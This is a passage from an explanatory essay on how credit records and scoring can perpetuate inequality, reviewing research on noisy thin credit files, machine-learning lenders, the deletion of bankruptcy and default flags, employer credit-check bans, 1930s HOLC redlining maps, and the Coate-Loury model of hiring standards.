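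The 52% applies to differences between places, and the evidence on race is more tentative. Black and white children who moved became more like residents of their own race in the new county, which suggests that childhood surroundings also affect the racial gap. Parents' credit scores alone account statistically for 37% of that gap, more than a person's own income does. One possible explanation is a loop across generations, in which lenders exclude parents and their children grow up with less experience of ordinary credit. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the correlation could have many other causes.

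### Thin files

A group's average score can be about right while many of its members have scores that are far too high or too low. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson examined such errors using credit reports on 50 million Americans. They measured accuracy by the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who pays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Among mortgage applicants, this measure was 7% lower for minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

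The difference came mostly from the data rather than the formula. It hardly changed when Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group or gave the groups equal weight in training. The score ranked a pair of people correctly 85% of the time when they had 10 to 14 accounts, but only 72% of the time when they had one or two. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have so few accounts. They were also more likely to have defaulted before, which makes future default harder to predict.

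Thin files, past defaults and a lack of variety in loan types together explain about half of the difference in accuracy, so thin files alone must explain less than half. The small difference in the average number of accounts at age 30 also suggests that thin files are a problem for a minority of people. Much of the unexplained half concerns people who have never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

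Noise can lead to refusals through statistical discrimination. A rational lender combines the applicant's score with the average for similar applicants:

**estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average**

The weight w is larger when the score is more precise. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a group's average applicant is at 50, the lender approves anyone it estimates at 65 or above, and one applicant's score puts her at 75. If w is 0.8, the lender estimates her at 70 and approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. That much extra noise would cut w to about 0.45 and the estimate to 61, so the lender would refuse her.

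The refusal also leaves her with no new loan to add to her file, so her next score will be almost as noisy as the last one, which makes another refusal more likely. Blattner and Nelson call this possible loop "credit score hysteresis", borrowing a term from research on long-term unemployment. They measured the noise and modelled the refusals but did not track people through the loop over time. In the South African experiment, which measured part of the loop, one loan had a small effect on the next.

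Credit-builder loans, which are meant to help people establish a credit record, don't reliably raise scores. *Credit building or credit crumbling?* (2022) reports a randomised trial in which they had no effect on scores on average. Some people's scores rose and others' fell, depending on what instalment loans they already had. The losses came from borrowers who fell behind on their existing debts.

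### What equal precision would change

Blattner and Nelson built a model of US mortgage lending to estimate how much the noise matters. They used the timing of bank inspections to measure how risky marginal applicants were. US regulators periodically check whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more in those areas shortly before an inspection. Among the additional borrowers, whom the banks would otherwise have refused, minority and non-minority borrowers defaulted at similar rates (6.9% and 6.3%), which is some evidence that the banks were applying a similar standard to both groups.

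In their model, Blattner and Nelson then made minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's, without changing anyone's likelihood of default. Approvals of minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of the increase came from lenders refusing fewer applicants whose true risk was low enough for a loan. For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because more precise scores also exposed some risky borrowers whom lenders had been approving.

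More precise scores raise approvals for minority applicants because lenders approve only about 35% of them, so the typical applicant is below the cutoff and needs a convincing score to stand out. If lenders approved nearly everyone, noise could protect weak applicants by making them look average. The model covers only one round of lending, so the estimate leaves out any effect of refusals on later credit files. If refusals keep those files thin, better data would have a larger long-run effect.

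Bakker and colleagues doubt that changes to credit scoring would close the gaps in access to credit, since scores already understate the differences in delinquency between groups. That argument is persuasive for average scores, but better data could still bring large gains for individuals, because a more accurate score could leave a group's average unchanged and still identify many more of its reliable payers.

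### Who gains from machine learning

Lenders could also try to get more out of the data they already have. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional statistics with machine learning for predicting default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In a simple model of the market, machine learning also increased differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

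Fuster and colleagues found that most of the increase came from the method's greater flexibility in finding patterns, and a smaller part from inferring people's race from other information. For example, a simple model might give everyone in some category a 10% risk of default, while a flexible one might split them into people with a 5% risk and people with a 15% risk. If 60% of the white borrowers and 40% of the Black borrowers are in the lower-risk group, the average predicted risk becomes 9% for white borrowers and 11% for Black borrowers, instead of 10% for both. Removing variables that stand in for race might not prevent this.

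Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reached the opposite conclusion for consumer credit in general. They trained a machine-learning model on Experian credit files and tested it on data from two years later. The model ranked pairs of people correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 85% for a conventional credit score. They estimated that the conventional score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that did not match their actual chance of default. Young, low-income and, in most cases, minority borrowers moved up in the model's ranking, especially those who did not later default.

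The reason seems to be that conventional scores penalise people heavily for having a short credit history and for seeking new credit. According to Albanesi and Vamossy, the length of a person's credit history accounts for about 15% of the variation in the conventional score but only 8% in theirs. Their model also improved accuracy most for people with thin files, which contradicts Blattner and Nelson's view that better algorithms can't do much about poor data.

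Differences between these studies could explain part of the disagreement. Fuster and colleagues looked at mortgage borrowers and the interest rates they would pay, while Albanesi and Vamossy ranked everyone with a credit file, including many people who would never take out a mortgage. The comparison also matters, because Blattner and Nelson's own machine-learning models were about as accurate as the commercial score for mortgage applicants, so there was no large overall gain in accuracy to distribute among them.

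Albanesi and Vamossy's finding on minorities is the weakest part of their case. Their credit files included ZIP codes but not race, and using ZIP codes hid the racial difference in the test of VantageScore. Their result for young borrowers is more reliable because the data include age. It is also the most relevant to the thin-file loop, since young people have had the least time to build a credit record.

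## What happens when a bad credit record is erased

Many countries require credit bureaus to delete old defaults after a set number of years. Researchers can use these deletions to measure the effect of the record itself, including whether it makes it harder to get a job, since many employers check applicants' credit reports. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* describes the fear of a poverty trap, in which people with bad credit can't find a job and so can't improve their credit.

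### Bankruptcy flags in the United States

Americans who file for bankruptcy get a flag on their credit reports. Those who file under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code hand over any assets the law doesn't protect, and the court cancels most of their debts. Those who file under Chapter 13 keep most of their assets but spend three to five years repaying part of what they owe. Credit bureaus delete the Chapter 13 flag after seven years and the Chapter 7 flag after ten.

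In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2016) studied the three years when Chapter 13 filers' flags had been deleted but Chapter 7 filers still had theirs. They measured how much Chapter 13 filers' outcomes changed after the deletion and subtracted the change among Chapter 7 filers over the same years. They compared changes because the two groups already differed in other ways. For example, Chapter 13 filers are more likely to have a mortgage. The method works if the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they had for most outcomes before the deletion. The data covered flags deleted between 2002 and 2011, with credit files for about 279,000 people and tax records for 3.5 million.

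Credit scores rose by 9 points at first, from an average of 594, and lenders extended much more credit. By the third year, people's credit card limits were $1,328 (almost 50%) higher than they would have been otherwise, and their card balances were $781 (43%) higher. The share with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points in the first year, entirely among people whose flags were deleted in 2008 or later, when mortgage lenders had become stricter.

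Employers hardly responded. After three years, the share of people with a wage job was 0.2 percentage points higher, from a starting level of 87.5%, and the 95% confidence interval ran from about zero to 0.4. The estimate for wages was slightly negative, and its interval ruled out a gain of more than 0.4%. The effects were no larger for non-white filers, although campaigners against employers' credit checks had worried most about minorities.

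Dobbie and colleagues think the reason is that an old bankruptcy helps predict how someone will handle a loan but not how well they will do a job. They tested this on people whose bankruptcy flags had just disappeared, so new lenders and employers could no longer see them. Over the next three years, these people were 5 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card than people with the same credit score who had never gone bankrupt, and 11 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a mortgage. But among people who had just started jobs in the same industry at similar wages, about 35% were still in the same job three years later, whether or not they had gone bankrupt.

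Staying in a job is a crude measure of performance, since good workers also leave for better jobs. The former bankrupts were also 2 percentage points less likely to be in the same job after one year, though that difference later vanished. Still, the explanation fits how employers use credit reports. In a 2010 survey that Dobbie and colleagues cite, only 2% of employers who checked credit did so when first screening applicants, and 58% waited until they had made an offer.

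An average over all filers could hide a larger effect on the few who faced a credit check. If one in ten applied for a job where the check mattered, an average effect of 0.4 points would mean 4 points for those applicants. So the study rules out a large average effect on former bankrupts, but the effect on an applicant for such a job could still be sizeable.

Debt itself seems to affect employment more than the record of it does. Dobbie and colleagues compare their result with earlier research by two of them, which found that Chapter 13 bankruptcy protection raised employment by 6.8 percentage points over five years. Protection cancels debts and stops creditors from taking money from wages, and these benefits far outweighed any harm from the bankruptcy flag.

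### Pawnshop borrowers in Sweden

Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, found a much larger effect on work. Swedish law allows a default to stay on record for at most three years, but credit bureaus used to delete defaults only on 31 December of the third year. From October 2003, they had to delete each one exactly three years after recording it.

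This shortened the wait for some people more than others. Someone who defaulted at the start of February 2000 kept the mark for three years and eight months, until the new rule began. Someone who defaulted on the same day in 2001 kept it for three years. People who defaulted in October or November of either year waited three years, so comparing these late defaulters shows how much the 2000 and 2001 groups would have diverged even with equal waits. Nobody could have timed a default to benefit, because the government announced the change only in 2003.

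The sample was about 15,000 people who had used pawnshops and had recently defaulted on a debt or bill. Deleting the mark about five and a half months earlier raised the share employed for the whole year by 2.8 percentage points, from 43%. The share with any wages rose by 3 points, from 79%, and that gain remained a year later.

Bos and colleagues estimate, by scaling up their results, that each extra year the mark stays visible reduces wages by about $1,000, roughly four times the fall in borrowing. This scaling is doubtful because the effect did not grow in proportion to time. People whose marks disappeared one month earlier gained about half as much, in percentage terms, as those whose marks disappeared seven months earlier, although both estimates are imprecise.

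More credit could have helped people find work, for instance by letting them pay for a car repair. To separate this effect from screening by employers, Bos and colleagues used the fact that lenders saw how many defaults a person had, while employers saw only a flag showing that there was at least one. When the flag disappeared, borrowing rose only among people with more than five defaults. But the chance of having wages rose by about 3 percentage points both for them and for people with fewer defaults, so access to credit can't easily explain the gain. Employers were probably using the flag to turn people away, and treating someone with one unpaid bill like someone with ten.

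### Why the results differ

| | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | Former bankrupts aged 30–54 | Pawnshop customers who had defaulted |
| Age of the mark when deleted | 7 years | 3 years or slightly more |
| Share with any wages beforehand | 87.5% | 79% |
| Change in that share (95% interval) | +0.2 points (0.0 to 0.4) | +3.0 points (0.6 to 5.3) |
| What employers could see | A detailed report without a score | One flag |

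The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Dobbie and colleagues point to how rare default is in Sweden. Fewer than 1% of households there were behind on a mortgage and fewer than 1% on other loans, while 21% of US households were late on some debt. A Swedish employer may therefore see a default as a much worse sign than a US employer would. This is plausible, though the surveys behind these figures asked different questions.

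In Sweden, the whole effect came from people with 11 years of schooling or less. Their chance of having wages rose by 4.4 percentage points, while better-educated people gained nothing. An employer who can look at a degree and a work history has less use for a credit flag. This fits the US explanation that employers usually have better information, but suggests the explanation fails for applicants with little else to show.

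The age of the bankruptcy could also matter, because employers may ignore one from seven years ago. Dobbie and colleagues tested this by looking at people who had gone bankrupt four to six years before their states banned employers from checking credit. Their employment did not improve either. That counts against age as the main reason, although the bans had exemptions and mostly came during or close to the Great Recession, which made their effects hard to separate from the recession's.

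The marks left on the record may be a better explanation. The Swedish sample excluded people who defaulted again within 20 months, so deletion often left a clean report. The average American filer's score rose from 594 to about 603, still far below the prime cutoff of 660. Removing one mark from a poor record may do little to change an employer's opinion. US employers might also treat ordinary default flags differently from bankruptcy flags. *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals* (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017) found that deleting default flags raised scores by 15 points and card limits by roughly 20%, but it had no data on jobs.

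### When lenders and employers know less about everyone

Both studies compare people whose marks disappeared with people whose marks remained. If lenders and employers became more cautious with everyone, the comparison would not capture any loss to other borrowers or job applicants. Such caution is more likely when a government deletes many records at once.

Suppose 20 of every 100 loan applicants have a past default and a 30% risk of defaulting again, while the other 80 have a 10% risk. If the lender can no longer tell the two groups apart, it has to assume the average risk of 14% for everyone, so the 20 get better terms and the 80 get worse ones.

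In February 2012, a new law in Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults, who each had less than about $5,000 in unpaid debt. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans but not others, such as those on department store cards. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) used machine learning to predict how much each borrower's defaults would cost a bank, with and without the deleted records.

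People whose predicted cost fell borrowed about 12% more after the deletion, and people whose predicted cost rose borrowed 6.4% less. The second group was larger and had borrowed more before it, so total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%. Predicted cost rose most for people with low incomes and short borrowing histories who had never defaulted but whose records resembled those of people who had. Borrowing among lower-income people as a whole fell by 4.2%.

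Liberman and colleagues estimate that the deletion lowered welfare, measured as total gains to borrowers and lenders. Giving more weight to the poor might not change this result, because many of the people the deletion hurt were also poor. But the estimate leaves out the value of deletion as insurance. Anyone might default after an illness or a recession, and might accept slightly worse loan terms now in return for a second chance later.

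A similar problem can arise when governments stop employers from seeing credit reports, as 11 US states had done by 2019. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2025) found that these bans lowered Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points, even though supporters had expected minorities to benefit. Their explanation is that interviews and other screening tools are noisier for Black applicants, so credit reports were worth more to them, even with their lower average credit. Without the reports, employers rely more on statistical discrimination, as lenders do when a credit file is thin.

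The evidence on bans is mixed, however. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employers' Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) found that the bans raised job-finding by about 28% among job-seekers in financial distress. Both findings could be right, since a ban may help people with bad records at the expense of applicants with good ones. Employers also looked for substitutes for credit checks. *No More Credit Score* (Shoag, 2016) found that job advertisements asked for more education and experience after the bans, which would make it harder for young people with neither to get hired.

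### Parents' credit and children's earnings

Borrowers' access to credit may affect their children's earnings even when it doesn't affect the borrowers' own. Braxton, Chikhale and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational Mobility and Credit*, linked US parents' credit files to their children's earnings as adults. They measured the parents' unused credit (the limits on credit cards and home-equity credit lines minus the balances) while the children were growing up. They estimate that 10% more unused credit raised the children's earnings at ages 25 to 35 by 0.5% to 0.6%, or about $200 a year for an extra $3,000 of credit at the sample's averages.

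Parents with more credit differ in many other ways, so the researchers looked for differences in credit that had little to do with the family. Card companies tend to raise limits as accounts get older. Parents who had opened their first account two years earlier than otherwise similar parents had limits about 9% higher and almost identical earnings. This comparison gave an estimate of 0.55%, which could still be too high if people who start borrowing early are better organised in ways that the data on age, income and wealth don't capture.

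The second comparison, which used the deletion of parents' bankruptcy and foreclosure flags, gave an estimate of 0.64%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.1%. Braxton and colleagues calculate that this is somewhat too high for families in general, because families who have been bankrupt are more sensitive to credit. Correcting for that brings the estimate close to 0.5%. Deletions after a child turned 18 had no effect on the child's earnings, which supports the idea that the money mattered during childhood. Parents with more credit spent more on childcare, and their children were more likely to finish college. When parents lost income, credit also softened the effect on their children.

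These estimates compare families with similar wealth, so they don't show what would happen if credit became easier for everyone. Braxton and colleagues modeled the period from the 1970s to the 2000s, when US credit limits rose and bankruptcy became less costly. In the model, higher limits helped poor families invest in their children, but easier bankruptcy led them to save less. The second effect was larger, so the link between parents' and children's earnings became 8% stronger. Bankruptcy can still help the families who use it. *Intergenerational Effects of Debt Relief* (2025) reports that each dollar of debt relief under Chapter 13 raised children's lifetime earnings by two dollars in present value.

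### Persistence and the spread from credit to work

The US flag deletions are close to a direct test of whether credit scores reinforce themselves. The gain in scores after deletion shrank from 9.4 points in the first year to 5.5 in the second and 2.2 in the third, even as credit limits kept rising. If higher scores led to cheaper credit, fewer missed payments and so still higher scores, the gain should have lasted or grown. Ordinary score differences between Americans in their twenties last far longer, with 91% remaining after 12 years. Low scores seem to persist mostly because people's circumstances keep causing new missed payments, and much less because lenders react to old marks.

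That conclusion is based on a small average change in the scores of people with a history of serious debt. Nearly all of the gain lasted among filers whose age and state predicted the highest scores, but it turned into a small loss among those with the lowest predicted scores. Feedback may therefore be stronger for people who are already close to getting good credit.

In the recurrence, the part of k that comes from a credit record's effect on the same person's job appears to be near zero for the average American bankrupt. It is probably larger for people employers know little about, such as the less-educated Swedes. The part that comes from the effect of parents' credit on their children's earnings could matter more. Suppose one group's income is 10% lower than another's, and lenders respond by giving it 20% less unused credit. Braxton and colleagues' main estimate then implies that the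 lower-income group's children will earn about 1.2% less, which adds 0.12 to k. With a b of 2% and a p of 0.6, as in the first section, the income gap would settle at about 7% instead of 5%.

The 20% figure is invented, because these studies don't measure how much lenders cut a group's credit when its income is lower. The true effect would be smaller if families with less access to credit saved more to make up for it.

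## The 1930s mortgage risk maps and their effects over decades

In the late 1930s, a US government agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), graded the mortgage risk of neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities, partly by the race of their residents. Its staff drew the maps without computers, using surveys and the opinions of local estate agents and lenders. But the grades were standardised and summed up risk in one letter, much as a modern score does in one number. Researchers have followed the graded neighbourhoods through seven decades of censuses.

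The HOLC maps are only partly comparable to modern credit scores. A map grade covered everyone in an area, whereas a credit score rates one person and leaves out race and address. HOLC also never updated its grades with new repayment data, so the maps can't show what happens when a model learns from its own decisions. They may still show how long a bad grade affects a place and the people in it, if lenders acted on the grade.

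### How the grades worked

Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in 1933 to rescue homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages in the Great Depression. It bought about a million loans from lenders and gave the borrowers easier terms. In 1935 it began surveying cities to judge the risks to the loans it now owned. Its agents graded each neighbourhood and filled in a standard form on its houses, prices, rents, incomes and residents.

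| Grade | Colour | What the forms described |
|---|---|---|
| A | Green | New, well-planned areas where lenders made their largest loans |
| B | Blue | Fully built areas, still good but no longer the most fashionable |
| C | Yellow | Ageing houses and "infiltration of a lower grade population" |
| D | Red | Areas where the changes under way in C had already happened |

Race sometimes decided an area's grade. One D area in Tacoma, Washington, might have been a "low yellow" without its Black and immigrant families, according to a form quoted in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021). *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) reports that in nine of the ten largest cities, over 97% of Black residents lived in areas that HOLC graded D. Still, 82% of the people in those D areas were white.

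The "red" in "redlining", which means refusing people credit because of where they live, comes from the colour used on these maps. HOLC could hardly have used the maps to refuse loans, because it had made about 90% of its loans before the mapping began. Any harm from the maps had to come through other lenders or agencies.

HOLC tried to keep the maps confidential, but local lenders helped to draw them, and 8 of the 14 people who reviewed Cleveland's map worked for lenders or as appraisers. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages against default, received copies sometime between 1937 and 1940. By 1949 it was insuring the mortgages on a third of newly built homes, and in its manuals it warned against "undesirable racial or nationality groups". Almost all of the FHA's own maps are lost, but one for Chicago survives. About 82% of the population there lived in areas that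 had the same grade on both agencies' maps.

### Comparing the two sides of a line

Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder used maps of 149 cities and census data from 1910 to 2010 to compare quarter-mile-wide strips on either side of the lines between grades. Even these neighbouring strips differed before the maps existed. In 1930, the Black share of the population was already 6 percentage points higher on the D side than on the C side, and the gap had grown from under 3 points in 1910.

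To allow for this, the researchers laid a half-mile grid over each city and used the grid lines that fell inside a single grade, where HOLC had drawn no boundary, as placebo boundaries. They gave the most weight to those whose two sides had differed as much, and diverged as fast, between 1910 and 1930 as the two sides of real boundaries. The racial gap across the placebo boundaries fell from 5 points in 1930 to about zero in 1960, while the gap across the real ones grew to 11 points by 1970. Because the two had followed similar trends until 1930, this difference suggests that those trends don't explain the whole gap across the real boundaries.

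They also made separate estimates using only the half of the real lines that were least likely to exist according to their statistical model. Agents may have drawn some of these just to close a shape on the map. The table shows both sets of estimates of how much a D grade, rather than a C, raised the Black share of the population.

| Year | Real lines compared with placebo boundaries (points) | Gap across the least likely lines (points) |
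|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 0 (starting point) | 0.7 |
| 1940 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1950 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| 1970 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| 1990 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2000 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The 95% interval for the 1970 placebo comparison runs from about 5 to 17 points, and the one for 2010 includes zero.

Housing followed a similar course. Home ownership was 3 to 4 percentage points lower on the D side until 1980 and 1 to 2 points lower from 1990 to 2010, while the gap across placebo boundaries closed quickly. House values were about 16% lower on the D side in 1930, 27% in 1980, 8% in 2000 and 3% in 2010. The rent gap peaked earlier. Unadjusted rents were 8% lower on the D side in 1930, 16% in 1950, 10% in 1980 and 2% in 2010.

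A feedback loop could produce this pattern. If lenders avoid an area, fewer people can buy homes there and prices fall. Some owners then owe more than their homes are worth and stop repairing them, which makes the next loan riskier.

In 1930, almost no Black people lived on either side of the lines between B and C areas. By 1970, the Black share was over 8 percentage points higher on the C side, but the gap had shrunk to about 2 points by 2010. Home ownership, however, was still 7 points lower on the C side in 2010, or 3.5 points lower across the least likely lines.

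### Children who lived near the lines

*The Long-run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children* (Aaronson, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) traced 4.6 million children from the mapped cities in the 1940 census to tax returns from 1974 and 1979, when they were in their mid-thirties to mid-fifties. The estimates use only children who had lived within a quarter of a mile of a real or placebo boundary, about 725,000 of them in the comparison of C and D neighborhoods. The education data come from a smaller group matched to the 2000 census. The ranges below come from the same two methods as before, and incomes are in 2000 dollars.

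| Loss from living on the lower-graded side | D instead of C | C instead of B |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 0.2 years | 0.2 years |
| Annual wages | $1,120 to $2,140 | $862 to $2,760 |
| Annual income from all sources | $1,440 to $2,250 | $2,480 to $5,890 |

The losses averaged 2.9% of wages and 4.3% of total income. The vast majority of the children were white, and the estimates for the others were too imprecise to be useful. The study therefore measures how much income people may have lost because of their neighborhood's low grade, but not how much the grades widened the income gap between Black and white Americans.

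The income losses are surprisingly large for such a small loss of schooling. If lost schooling explained all of them, a year of education would have to raise earnings by about 14%, while other research on the period suggests 7% to 10%. The researchers think unstable housing or the loss of family businesses could account for the rest.

The children's ages raise another doubt. Those aged 9 to 16 in 1940 lost at least as much as younger children, although they had fewer years left at home after HOLC drew the maps. If a shortage of credit gradually damaged a neighbourhood, younger children should have lost more. Perhaps older children lost as much because their parents' homes fell in value just as they were about to choose whether to attend college. But families on the two sides could also have already differed in ways the census didn't record.

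### The case against blaming the maps

Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues argue that the lines mostly followed existing differences between neighbourhoods. Using addresses in the 1930 census, they found that houses just inside a D area were worth about 9% less than houses just across the line in a C area, and that residents on the D side had lower-paid occupations. When the researchers shifted the lines at random by up to 250 metres, fewer than 2% of the random placements produced as large a drop in house values as the real ones, so the agents had evidently drawn the lines where neighbourhoods already changed.

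This is a serious problem for the placebo boundaries. Two pairs of streets might look identical in the censuses of 1910 to 1930, but a local estate agent might know that one street in the first pair was about to decline. HOLC would then draw a line between the streets in that pair but not between those in the other. The later gap would reflect the agent's good judgement, but comparing it with the placebo boundary would make it seem that no gap would have opened without the map.

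Some evidence suggests that the agents judged trends well. House prices did much better during the 1930s in areas they expected to improve than in areas they expected to decline. But the agents made these predictions between 1937 and 1940, when most of the decade's changes had already happened, so this doesn't show that they could foresee the next thirty years.

Fishback and colleagues also tested whether agents had marked down sound neighbourhoods because Black people lived there. If so, D areas with many Black residents should have been better off economically than other D areas, but they were worse off. Moving every C–D boundary 100 metres into the D area would have taken about 20% of Black households out of the D grade. Regrading only the unusual cluster of Black households just inside the D areas would have taken out about 3%. The researchers conclude that racial bias in drawing the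 maps explains at most 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D areas. They attribute the rest mainly to earlier discrimination, which had left Black families with few choices outside the poorest districts.

This is evidence that the maps added little initial bias (b in the recurrence). Feedback (k) could still have been large, since even an accurate grade can lead lenders to refuse new loans because of an old disadvantage.

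To study who made those refusals, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, used county land records to find over 16,000 mortgages in three cities that HOLC had made or the FHA had insured.

| City | Black share of homeowners, 1930 | Black share of HOLC borrowers | FHA-insured loans to Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 4% | about 10% | 25 |
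| Peoria | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Greensboro | 22.9% | 21.5% | 1 |

HOLC therefore lent widely to Black homeowners, although individual applicants may still have faced discrimination. The FHA almost completely excluded them, both before and after HOLC mapped these cities. It favoured new suburban houses and opposed racial mixing. Many of its rare loans to Black borrowers in Baltimore went to Morgan Park, a well-off, isolated district that a Black college had developed for Black residents.

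The FHA had little need for HOLC's maps. By the end of 1935, it had data on race and housing for individual blocks in over 100 cities, which allowed much more precise discrimination than a red area on a map where most residents were white.

### Which estimates survive

In their study of children, Aaronson and colleagues accept that nobody may ever know how much the HOLC maps themselves mattered. They suggest treating the estimates as a proxy for redlining in general, including the FHA's. They also note that the FHA insured a few loans in D areas before 1937 and almost none afterwards, so the maps might have modestly influenced the agency.

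On this reading, they argue, the estimates are probably too low, because the FHA's lines didn't always match HOLC's and the mismatch would blur the comparison. But if the agents noticed signs of decline that the census missed, the estimates would be too high, so it isn't safe to call them a lower bound.

The best reply to the forecasting objection comes from comparing whole cities. HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so whether a city was mapped did not depend on an agent's view of a particular street. Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities just above this size with 26 unmapped cities just below it. Between 1930 and 1980, home ownership rose from 48% to 55% in the mapped cities and from 46% to 58% in the others, so it grew 5 points less in the mapped cities. House values and rents also grew more slowly there. They found no similar pattern around a population of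 25,000, where cities on both sides were unmapped.

This evidence is helpful but not decisive. It covers only 53 small cities, and city size affected more than whether a city was mapped. In 1942 the Census Bureau published block-level data, including race, for cities with more than 50,000 people. The mapped cities were closer to that threshold in 1930, so more of them had probably passed it by 1940. Lenders there could have used the new data to discriminate without seeing a HOLC map.

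The evidence does not support the popular claim that HOLC used its maps to deny mortgages to Black families, and no one has established that the maps alone caused the later gaps. The gaps of 4 to 9 points across the least likely lines between 1950 and 1980 are the most credible estimates of harm, because the two sides were so similar in 1930. These gaps probably reflect redlining by several institutions. For the children, the smaller estimates, a loss of 1% to 2% of wages, seem safer to rely on.

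Even if the estimates are right, the maps explain less than half of the inequality between neighbourhoods. Aaronson and colleagues calculate that the maps account for 15% to 30% of the gaps between C and D areas in Black population share and home ownership from 1950 to 1980, and 40% of the gap in house values.

### After redlining became illegal

Congress banned racial discrimination in housing, including home loans, in 1968. In 1977 it also told regulators to check whether banks were serving poorer areas. The maps' estimated effect on segregation peaked at 11.1 points in 1970 and fell to 1.9 by 2010. If the rate of decline was constant, 64% of the effect remained after each decade, or about 27% after a thirty-year generation.

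Steady discrimination and slow fading are enough to explain the forty-year rise before 1970, without a runaway feedback loop. Suppose that, in the recurrence, redlining added 4 points to the gap each decade and 64% of the existing gap carried over (p + k = 0.64). The gap would be 4.0, 6.6, 8.2 and 9.2 points in 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1970. If redlining then stopped, the gap would shrink to 5.9, 3.8, 2.4 and 1.6 points over the next four decades. These figures are fairly close to the estimates in the table, although the 4 points and the 64% were chosen to fit them. How much of the 64% was feedback cannot be determined from the data.

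It is uncertain how fast the gaps faded. They fell most steeply between 1980 and 1990, when the researchers had to switch from data on large census tracts to data on small blocks. The gaps still rose and then fell when the researchers used tract data throughout, but the switch could still distort the measured rate of decline. From 1990 to 2010, about 78% of the gap remained after each decade, though the gaps were by then too small to measure precisely.

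The new laws may have helped close the gap between C and D areas by pushing credit back into D areas, as well as by stopping the discrimination. Aaronson and colleagues suggest that the 1977 law helped D areas more than C areas because more poor people lived in D areas, which could explain why home ownership recovered along the C-D borders but not the B-C borders. If so, the gap would have lasted longer if regulators had only ended the old rule.

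These figures also describe places, whose residents change. By the 1970s, about 96% of the children in the tax study had left the census tract where they grew up, yet those from the lower-graded side still earned less. A neighbourhood can therefore recover while the people who grew up there remain worse off, and they may pass some of that loss on to their own children.

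## Hiring standards that discourage workers from investing in skills

Children on the lower-graded side of the 1930s mortgage lines got slightly less schooling, perhaps because their families had less money. People may also learn less because they expect employers to turn them down anyway. Employers then find fewer skilled workers in that group, which seems to justify turning them down. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models this loop, and computer scientists have since extended the model to algorithms.

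### How identical groups end up with different skills

In the model, every worker wants a skilled job, but only those who have paid for training can do it well. Training costs some people more than others, and the range of costs is the same in both groups. Employers can't see who has trained, only each applicant's group and a noisy signal, such as a test score or an interview. They hire applicants whose signal reaches a standard s, which they can set differently for each group.

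A worker trains if her cost, c, is no more than the benefit she expects:

**c ≤ ω × [Fu(s) − Fq(s)]**

Here ω is what the skilled job is worth to her, Fu(s) is the chance that an untrained worker falls short of the standard, and Fq(s) is the chance that a trained worker does. The term in brackets is therefore how much training raises her chance of getting the job. It is small if the standard is very low, because nearly everyone gets in, and if it is very high, because hardly anyone does.

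Employers gain xq from a trained worker in the skilled job and lose xu from an untrained one. If they believe that a share π of an applicant's group has trained, they hire her when

**xq / xu ≥ [(1 − π) / π] × [fu(θ) / fq(θ)]**

where θ is her signal and the last bracket is how much likelier that signal is to come from an untrained worker than from a trained one. The lower π is, the better her signal has to be. In a steady state, the share of the group that trains is exactly the share employers expected when they set the standard.

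Two groups, W and B, can settle in different steady states, as in this example with invented numbers. The skilled job is worth $80,000 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly from zero to $100,000. Half of trained workers pass a test and half get an unclear result. Among untrained workers, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. An employer gains $20,000 from hiring a trained worker and loses $50,000 from hiring an untrained one, so it hires someone with an unclear result only if she is at least 71% likely to be trained.

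| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' response to an unclear result | Hire | Refuse |
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of the job without training | 20% | 0% |
| Expected benefit of training | $64,000 | $40,000 |
| Share who train | 64% | 40% |
| Trained share of those with unclear results | 82% | 63% |
| Share who get the skilled job | 71% | 20% |

Each column shows a self-sustaining outcome. In W, 82% of the people with unclear results have trained, so employers are right to hire them, which makes training worthwhile for 64% of the group. In B, 63% of the people with unclear results have trained, so employers are right to refuse them, and only 40% of the group find training worthwhile. The groups have the same abilities and costs, and either could have ended up in either column.

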